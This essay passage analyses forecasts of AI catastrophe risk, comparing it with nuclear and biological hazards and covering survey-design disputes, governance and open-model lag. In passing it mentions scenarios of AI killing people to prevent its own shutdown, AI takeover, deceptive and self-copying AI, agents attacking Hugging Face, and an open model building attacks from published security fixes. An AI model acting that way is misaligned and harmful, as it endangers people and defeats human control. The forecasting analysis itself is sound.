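This also shows how much disagreement about the pace of progress can affect the total risk. In February 2026, the middle half of the panel's experts gave the rapid scenario a probability between 10% and 30%. If they all accepted the 2% risk for the slow scenario and the 10% risk for the rapid one, and used 2% for the moderate scenario too, their total risk would range from 2.8% to 4.4%. The median superforecaster gave the rapid scenario 15% and the median expert gave it 20%, which changes the total by only 0.4 percentage points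 under the same assumptions. In the 2022 tournament, the corresponding groups' forecasts for the same outcome were about ten percentage points apart.

The panel and the tournament had different participants, so the comparison is loose. But it fits another finding from the panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the fourth survey, experts and superforecasters usually expected similar amounts of progress, and the experts expected more when the two groups differed. If the panel's groups disagree about catastrophe as much as the tournament's groups did, the pace of progress by 2030 can explain very little of that disagreement.

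Karger and colleagues measured something similar for economic growth in the late 2040s. Disagreement about what would happen within a scenario accounted for 26% of the variation in experts' forecasts, and disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone with the panel's individual answers could do the same calculation for catastrophe, which would be far more informative than the medians.

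The 3.8% to 7.8% range is only an illustration, partly because medians don't combine this way. Suppose three experts give the rapid scenario probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%, and put the risk within it at 50%, 5% and 10% respectively. The median probability times the median risk is 20% × 10%, or 2%, but the median of the experts' own products (5%, 1% and 6%) is 5%. The weights also come from 2025 and the risks from 2026 and, more importantly, the weights may not be probabilities.

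### The dispute over the scenario probabilities

In the first survey, the institute wanted a question it could eventually score, so it asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress. But Murphy and colleagues originally reported the average answer for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also described it that way.

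In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that an expert's probability of rapid progress can be very different from her forecast of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid". Suppose, using numbers adapted from titotal's, that an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her average forecast for the share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. This is the right answer to the institute's question, because its scoring rule rewards forecasting the average.

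If everyone had reasoned like this, an answer of 23% would imply only about a 4% chance of rapid progress, and the lower end of the combined estimate would fall from 3.8% to 2.3%.

More likely, many people gave their probability of rapid progress. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and the institute didn't repeat at the end what it was asking for. At least one superforecaster later admitted to misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did too.

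The institute's researchers corrected the wording of their report. They defended the question, saying that they can check its answer in 2030 and that they trust the panel's collective judgement more than any one expert's. They also said that the problem has little effect on the report's main findings, which rest on many other questions. That is fair, and the Wave 9 risks don't depend on these percentages either. Still, titotal has a good case for asking people directly how likely they think each scenario is, and adding a question that the institute can score.

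Later results make the error look less serious. In February 2026, the panel answered a shortened version of Karger and colleagues' survey, which asked how likely it was that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. The median answers were 24% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid, close to the earlier averages. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these weights give a combined risk of 3.7% to 8.0%. Experts in Karger and colleagues' own sample gave rapid progress a median of only 10%, so the choice of experts may matter as much as the wording.

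Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with spotting the mistake, also objected to the scenarios themselves. Bouchard considered even the slow one extremely optimistic and guessed that AI had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching it by the end of 2030. That scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, but forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. When a survey's lowest option already assumes a lot of progress, respondents may take that as a hint about what is normal and raise their estimates.

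One of the panel's researchers replied that "best match" lets people choose the slow scenario even if they expect less progress than it describes. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The institute would have to test different scenarios to find out how much the wording matters. It has good reason to do so, because the answer format had a millionfold effect on the public's extinction estimates.

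### When rapid progress might arrive

In the panel's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would arrive. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

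These dates are hard to reconcile with the scenario forecasts. The 25% chance of AGI by 2039 assumes that AGI happens at all, which has an 80% chance, so the overall chance is about 20%. The median expert therefore gives the same 20% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and to AGI by 2039. Both answers can be right, because AGI requires success in every non-physical occupation, while the rapid scenario only has to be the best match. But they suggest that many experts use "rapid" for AI that falls well short of AGI. If so, the 10% risk estimate for the rapid scenario is not an estimate of the risk if AGI arrives by 2030.

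Experts in the eighth survey also underestimated near-term progress. They forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert didn't expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks until 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Even if the task length doubled only once a year from May 2026, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

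By late 2026, AI has probably reached the slow scenario in software. A model that succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks could plausibly do half of the jobs that take a day, although METR's tasks are tidier than real freelance work. Bouchard's 0.1% now looks far too low for the software part of the scenario, but may still be reasonable for the robots. The rapid scenario, in which automated researchers finish years of work in months or days, is further away. METR concluded from its study of Anthropic that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

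The slow forecast assumes that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, which would require progress in software to almost stop soon after the survey. The 2% risk therefore applies to a future in which AI development stalls, perhaps because of technical limits, a shortage of chips or government restrictions, each of which could itself lower the risk. The experts also answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. Both events could lead them to raise their estimates, because the attack makes AI seem more dangerous at any given pace and the report makes rapid progress seem more likely.

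## Nuclear and biological risks beside AI in the forecasts

AI might contribute to a catastrophe by helping someone make a pathogen or by unsettling the balance between nuclear powers. Forecasters usually give separate figures for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, so each figure depends on which hazard they count such a catastrophe under. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Faster AI progress would make such comparisons harder, because AI would contribute to more of the disasters that people now count under other hazards.

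### The main hazards compared

Ord published his estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) and meant them to show only the right order of magnitude. Hadshar lists them next to the median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters.

| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: global catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
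| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 9.05% | 1% |

The pathogen forecasts are weaker evidence than the others. The Forecasting Research Institute's funders worried that debating the pathogen questions might spread dangerous ideas, so superforecasters answered them only once, in a survey after the tournament. The table's four extinction forecasts for individual causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% for all causes. Superforecasters estimated the total separately, and some may have had other disasters in mind.

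Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about the risk from nuclear weapons, but his figure for engineered pathogens is 330 times theirs. Ord's forecasts cover a broader outcome and run to a later date, but this can hardly explain the whole gap, since the same differences apply to nuclear weapons. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, which seems to overstate their agreement. Ord considers AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters' extinction forecast for AI is only five times their forecast for nuclear weapons.

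Ord's nuclear figure may also be out of date. *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024) argues that the risk of nuclear war has risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons has since expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026).

### Why nuclear war ranks high for catastrophe and low for extinction

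A nuclear catastrophe requires no new invention, because nine countries already have the weapons. Leaders have come close to using them during crises and false alarms, but forecasters can't get a usable frequency from history. The bombings of 1945 killed far less than a tenth of humanity, so forecasters in the tournament most often started from zero catastrophes in 77 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the nuclear forecasts.

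Some participants then applied the rule of three, under which something that has never happened in n years probably has an annual chance below 3/n, or 3.9% in this case. That ceiling is about 75 times the annual rate implied by the superforecasters' 4% by 2100, so their figure comes mostly from judgement about deterrence, leaders and near misses. One team found that different starting points could change the answer tenfold or more.

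Extinction would take much more than a large war. Participants expected a conflict between great powers to hit the Northern Hemisphere hardest, and they thought people on remote Pacific islands or in the Arctic were unlikely targets. The main way a nuclear war could kill nearly everyone is through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Nobody has been able to test the models of nuclear winter. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

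The tournament's 13 nuclear experts forecast an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons. Their forecast is twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and more than seven times the superforecasters' for extinction. The institute suggests that the two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

Dividing the superforecasters' extinction forecasts by their catastrophe forecasts gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe of each kind would kill nearly everyone. That chance is about one in 54 for nuclear weapons, one in 80 for engineered pathogens and one in 560 for natural pathogens, but nearly one in five for AI. AI's share therefore rises from 27% of the table's four catastrophe forecasts combined to 82% of the four extinction forecasts combined.

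The most likely reason is that survivors of a war or pandemic can start to recover, whereas a hostile AI could keep acting against them. Tournament teams imagined AI systems that use up resources people need, cool the planet to suit their hardware, or kill people to prevent a shutdown. Several teams also listed nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the means an AI might use. The 0.38% estimate for AI may therefore include extinctions that an AI causes through nuclear war or a pandemic.

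The ranking also changes with the deadline. The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but less than twice as likely by 2100. They spread nuclear risk almost evenly over the century and expected most of the AI risk to come later. Someone who expected advanced AI sooner would also expect that risk sooner, so AI would overtake nuclear weapons earlier in their forecast, if at all.

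### Where to count a disaster with several causes

Seven members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated the chance that each of several hazards would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Their combined estimates were 23% for war, 10% for AI and 2.2% for biological weapons. They counted an event under every heading that applied, so an AI-designed pathogen used in a third world war would count as an AI disaster, a biological attack and a world war.

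One forecaster's comments show how large the overlap can be. This person gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within the ten years. They put the chance of such a war at 60% if it arrived, because of destabilisation, and 25% if it didn't, which makes 39% overall. What appear to be the same person's figures for AI, which include wars fought with AI, are 70% with superintelligence and 20% without, or 40% overall. The chance of at least one of the two disasters could be anywhere from 43%, with the most overlap these figures allow, to 67%, with the least.

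Faster AI progress makes the choice of heading matter more. Suppose a forecaster expects the following global catastrophes by 2100. (The numbers are invented.)

| Kind of catastrophe | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or pandemic in which AI plays no important part | 4% | 4% |
| Nuclear war or pandemic that AI helps to cause | 1% | 5% |
| AI takeover without nuclear weapons or pathogens | 1% | 3% |
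| Total | 6% | 12% |

If the forecaster classifies disasters by the weapon used, AI risk is 1% under slow progress and 3% under rapid progress. If every disaster that AI helped to cause counts as an AI disaster, AI risk is 2% under slow progress and 8% under rapid progress. The choice therefore moves one percentage point between categories when progress is slow and five when it is rapid. If the forecaster counted the overlap in both categories, as Samotsvety did, the separate risks under rapid progress would add up to 17%, although the total risk is 12%.

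The risk not attributed to AI rises from 5% to 9% under the weapon rule and stays at 4% under the other rule. LEAP's experts put it at about 5% at either pace, so they were probably counting AI-assisted disasters as AI disasters, unless they thought AI would hardly affect the chance of a war or a pandemic.

Neither rule is ideal for measuring what AI adds. A terrorist might ask a chatbot for something a textbook also explains, in which case the attack would have happened without AI. AI could also prevent pandemics by speeding up vaccine development, which no count of AI disasters would show. Comparing the total risk at each pace of progress avoids both problems. In the example, rapid progress adds six points of risk regardless of how they are labeled, though in real forecasts some of the difference could come from confounders.

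The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula that helps explain why blame is hard to divide:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

AI could strengthen attackers, add weak points to complicated systems, and leave less time to respond. If AI raised each of these three factors by half, and the factors multiply, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high (1.5³). A 1% risk would become 3.4%, so AI would add 2.4 percentage points, even though it would play some part in all the disasters included in the 3.4%.

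### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

Some tournament participants ruled out a nuclear catastrophe caused by terrorists because they thought terrorists couldn't get hundreds of weapons. A pathogen can spread by itself, so AI that makes individuals or small groups more capable could increase biological risk much more directly than nuclear risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) tried to measure AI's effect on biological risk with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert's forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

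In another scenario, AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% with two sets of safeguards. Under the first, AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. Under the second, governments would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. A faster takeoff would leave less time to pass such laws, however effective they might be.

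An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is thousands of times smaller than a global catastrophe. But if AI also made the worst engineered pandemics five times as likely for the rest of the century, the superforecasters' 0.8% for engineered pathogens would rise to about 4%, the same as their figure for nuclear weapons. The increase of about three points would be larger than their 2.13% for AI, so counting these pandemics as AI disasters would more than double their AI estimate.

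There is good reason to doubt the fivefold increase. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Some months later, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a very similar outbreak in 2028. Their median forecast was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

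The two surveys had different participants, and some people in the later one may not have known about o3's result. Still, the median hadn't moved towards 1.5% after the condition was met. People may say that an AI advance would make the world much more dangerous and then react far less when it happens, perhaps because they see that little else has changed. The same could be true of LEAP's forecasts for rapid progress.

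### A laboratory trial with novices

Troubleshooting questions on a computer don't show whether AI can help a beginner do the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading AI models. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

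Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three main tasks. The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most of the procedures, but the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

So few people succeeded that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the main tasks. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models probably didn't give many beginners a virologist's skills, but a moderate benefit is quite possible.

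An attacker would face difficulties that the trial left out, such as obtaining equipment and combining the tasks into one project. But an attacker might have more training, more time and newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Before the results were known, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' study expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Virologists were the furthest off, with 30% and 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

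They also said how the results of a future trial would change their forecasts. If 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of people without it, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%. If half succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the earlier study's scenario where half of non-experts can make influenza. Forecasters seem fairly consistent about how much danger comes from practical skill, but they are much less reliable about how quickly better test results lead to that skill.

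AI could therefore take off very quickly at tasks done on a computer while practical biological risk rose more slowly, though this delay might not last. The median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' study expected only 11% of people with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2030, which seems low if AI is superhuman by then and can guide each step by video.

### Nuclear deterrence during a takeoff

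Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1%.

That 1% is about 0.05% a year. The tournament's superforecasters had implied a higher rate, about 0.06% a year up to 2050, for a nuclear disaster at least 80 times as deadly, even though larger disasters should be less likely. The forecasts were made two years apart by different groups, but the mismatch is still a good reason not to give much weight to the gap between 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI.

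Conflicts between states and the spread of nuclear weapons had the largest effects on the 2024 forecasts. The median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. So if AI makes nuclear war more likely, it may do so mainly by making governments more willing to fight.

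A more familiar fear is that states will put AI in charge of nuclear weapons. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked professional forecasters whether neural networks would be an essential component of nuclear command systems by 2028. The forecasters gave a 20% chance for the United States and 15% for China, counting only cases that become public by 2038.

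Secrecy makes these figures look low. One forecaster thought China was 70% likely to do it but only 15% likely to be found out if it did, which gives about 10%. However, the question covers much more than decisions to launch, and the forecasters mostly imagined limited uses, such as cleaning up noisy signals or planning missile paths, perhaps with an older system running alongside as a check.

AI could also threaten second-strike forces, the weapons a country expects to have left for retaliation after a surprise attack. Missile submarines suit this role because they are hard to find. If AI made them easy to track, an attacker might hope to escape retaliation, and the other side might feel pressure to fire first. Yet in Williams and colleagues' study, submarines becoming more detectable didn't change the median forecast.

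That may be right if detection improves gradually, since the threatened country could build more submarines or hide other missiles. In a fast takeoff, one country might learn to locate nearly all of a rival's weapons before the rival could adapt, so the argument is less reassuring. The forecast doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

A government might also attack a rival that was close to superintelligence, because it feared that its own nuclear weapons would soon be useless as a deterrent. The closest thing to a forecast of this is the Samotsvety member's increase in the chance of a major war from 25% to 60%, which covers every kind of destabilisation. Takeoff speed could raise or lower this risk. In a takeoff of three months, the threatened government might not realise what was happening until it was over. A takeoff of several years would give it time to plan an attack, but also to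 catch up or negotiate. Such a war could start before any AI had harmed anyone, so some forecasters would count it as an AI disaster and others as an ordinary nuclear war.

### What a delay would have to achieve

Delaying advanced AI gives people more time to make it safe, but other dangers continue in the meantime. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, or about 0.05% a year over 78 years. A ten-year delay therefore carries about a 0.5% chance of nuclear catastrophe. On this comparison alone, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that.

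How demanding this is depends on the outcome and on whose forecasts we use.

| Forecasts used | Nuclear risk over ten years | AI risk by 2100 | Share of AI risk the delay must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.52% | 2.13% | 24% |
| Experts, catastrophe | 1.06% | 12% | 9% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0095% | 0.38% | 2.5% |
| Experts, extinction | 0.07% | 3% | 2.4% |

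Superforecasters who want to prevent any global catastrophe should support a ten-year delay only if it would remove about a quarter of the AI risk. If they care only about extinction, removing a fortieth of the AI extinction risk would be enough. The calculation treats each AI forecast as the risk without a delay and leaves out any benefits AI might bring to health or prosperity in those ten years.

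The half-point estimate also assumes that AI would end the nuclear danger as soon as it arrived. If nuclear risk stayed the same after AI arrived, a delay would not add to it. If AI made war more likely, delaying it would lower nuclear risk for those ten years. Half a point is therefore close to the most nuclear risk that a delay would add under these forecasts. Governments could also reduce nuclear risk directly. Williams and colleagues' experts thought that six policies together, including a secure crisis communications network, would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

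*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar comparison with Ord's figures. It uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as nuclear war, which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, and step risks, such as creating superintelligence, which come with a single transition. The essay guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural hazards together add about 0.003 points a year, so each year of delay appears to remove about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

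That one-point figure rests almost entirely on a guess that alignment will take about 50 years of steady progress. Someone like Yudkowsky, who doubts that extra years would solve the problem, would put the figure much closer to zero.

The essay's best argument against delay is that other dangerous technologies, including engineered pathogens, may arrive first, and that an aligned superintelligence could protect people from them. It adds Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other and unforeseen technologies to get about 8% over the century. Spread evenly, that is 0.8 percentage points per decade, so a ten-year delay would have to remove about a twelfth of Ord's 10% risk from AI to break even. But AI may speed up the invention of these technologies, in which case delaying AI would also delay some of the dangers it is supposed to protect people from.

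Like longer timelines, a slower takeoff means more years of nuclear risk. Stretching a takeoff from one year to five adds about 0.2 percentage points at the usual rate. The rate might be higher than usual, because AI could alarm rival governments before anyone trusted it to keep the peace. If it were five times as high, the four extra years would add about one point. That is nearly half of the superforecasters' estimate for an AI catastrophe, so they would accept it only if they thought a slower takeoff was much safer. Anna's risk estimate is 15 points higher for a fast takeoff than for a slow one, so for her, slowing down would be worth the added nuclear risk even if speed itself were responsible for only a tenth of that difference, or 1.5 points.

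## Proliferation and weak governance in the forecasts

A forecast of AI risk already includes a guess about how governments and companies will respond, so a low figure doesn't always mean that the forecaster thinks AI is safe. Suppose Dan and Eva both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%. Dan would say 2% whatever governments did. Eva thinks the risk is 21% without effective rules and 1% with them, but she is 95% sure that effective rules will come. Her total is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21%, which is also 2%. (These numbers are invented.)

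Eva's estimate would rise from 2% to 21% if a government took it as a reason not to regulate AI. Takeoff speed also affects her estimate much more than Dan's. If a fast takeoff gave effective rules only a 50% chance of arriving in time, she would put the risk in that case at 11%, while Dan would still say 2%.

Some real forecasters reason like Eva. In the eight-week project, three concerned participants lowered their estimates because policymakers and the public had become more attentive. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules. But most studies don't ask people which rules they are assuming, so nobody can tell how much of a low estimate depends on those rules.

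### Risk with and without new safeguards

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to separating the two. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do over the next five years. The estimates covered a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

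For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, catastrophe, meant at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to democracy. Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

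| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts seem to think cost-effective measures would reduce the risk from competition more than the risk from concentration of power. Their estimates for the two risks start at similar levels, but with the measures in place, the estimate for competition falls by more than half and the one for concentration of power by about two fifths. One expert's explanation was that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to gain from it, an advantage that technical measures can't easily reverse. The contrast is only suggestive, because each expert rated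 only risks in their own field and the margins of error are wide.

The mitigation scenario was deliberately vague, so experts probably imagined different policies. None gave separate answers for fast and slow takeoffs. If a takeoff were too fast for new measures to take effect, the business-as-usual figures might be more relevant. For the risks in the table, losing the mitigations would make a catastrophe roughly twice as likely, even if AI were no more dangerous.

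### Why these are not extinction forecasts

The tournament's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030, and its superforecasters gave 0.01%. The Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is 60 times the first figure and 2,100 times the second, but these ratios don't measure how pessimistic the panel is compared with the tournament's forecasters.

Much of the gap could come from the $100 billion threshold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. LEAP's median expert expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, and gives a one in four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. These totals include crimes that don't involve AI, but with losses this large, a forecaster could think a $100 billion loss quite likely and extinction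 extremely unlikely.

The harms within the top level also vary in severity. The Delphi researchers acknowledge that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The 24 risks also overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) therefore warns against combining the percentages into one overall risk.

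The Delphi researchers also accept that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. But they make a good case that the results matter for policy. They think many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of such a disaster within five years as intolerable, whether or not anyone expects extinction.

### When experts expect governments to act

In LEAP's ninth survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block or limit an AI system's first public release for safety reasons. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

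People who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that AI was already dangerous enough to restrict. They also pointed to powers that the EU would gain under its AI Act in August 2026. People who expected a later restriction thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and said that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

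On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows that a government can use existing powers to restrict a particular model.

A typical LEAP expert can't be as confident as Eva that governments will act in time, at least if effective rules would involve blocking a release by 2030. But rules on releases might not affect a takeoff much. In a software-only intelligence explosion, a company could spend months using its models to build better ones before releasing any. A government that only controlled releases would have no reason to intervene until the most dangerous period was under way.

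The panel also considered whether AI could weaken democratic governments. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, and the median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. The median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by then if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Experts with higher estimates thought AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

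A permanent authoritarian turn could be an existential catastrophe, but forecasts based on deaths leave out most of this danger. The forecast is also conditional on rapid progress by 2030 rather than on a fast takeoff. However, a government that gained a decisive advantage in a fast takeoff might be especially hard to remove.

### Two clocks for spread and defence

Once AI gains a dangerous ability, the risk of misuse depends on whether people build defences or make rules in the limited time before others can use it freely. A company can monitor users of a closed model, block them or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with an open-weight model once people have downloaded their own copies, which they can also modify.

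Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its capabilities index, since January 2026. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the four-month estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models* also suggests that public benchmarks may understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

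Open models have lagged somewhat further behind closed models in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulation weaker evidence, and warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

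In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Open models that lag can still do harm. A joint British and American test found that another open model, Kimi K3, was well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks, but its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

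Defences can take longer than expected to reach everyone, even when a fix already exists. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for Firefox to work out how to attack users who hadn't yet received them. It produced working one-click attacks for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Laws take even longer. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, at least five times as long as the cyber lag that AISI measured.

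A simple model shows how takeoff speed affects the race between the spread of dangerous AI abilities and the development of defences. Suppose AI gains these abilities at a steady rate during takeoff, each ability spreads after six months, and people need twelve months to build a defence against it.

| Length of takeoff | Abilities that have spread by the end | Abilities with a defence by the end | Spread but undefended |
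|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 years | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| 20 years | 97.5% | 95% | 2.5% |

A slower takeoff allows more spread and also more defence. Judged by the last column, the worst takeoff is of intermediate length, lasting about as long as it takes to build a defence. A three-month takeoff looks safe there only because nothing has time to spread, and it could still end with one misaligned or abusive actor in control.

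The last column also counts only abilities that are undefended when the takeoff ends. Before then, each ability is available to people who could misuse it, with no defence ready, for an average of about five months in a five-year takeoff and six weeks in a one-year takeoff. Someone worried mainly about misuse could therefore reasonably consider the longer takeoff more dangerous, unless the extra time also made defences faster to build.

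The six-month lag may depend on takeoff speed. If open models stayed the same number of capability points behind while the pace of progress doubled, the lag would fall to three months. The lag would grow if leading companies stopped publishing their methods and kept their best models for internal research. The present figures don't show which is more likely, because they mostly cover a period when companies were releasing their models to customers.

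### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argues that the spread of a technology could be disastrous even without superintelligence. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball" that almost inevitably destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that governments can control. Bostrom thinks civilisation might not have survived their discovery if people could have made them by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass.

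Bostrom claims that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. He thinks the danger comes from three features of the present world: states have limited ability to stop individuals from doing things nearly everyone opposes, the world has no reliable way to solve problems between states, and some people among the billions alive will want to cause destruction.

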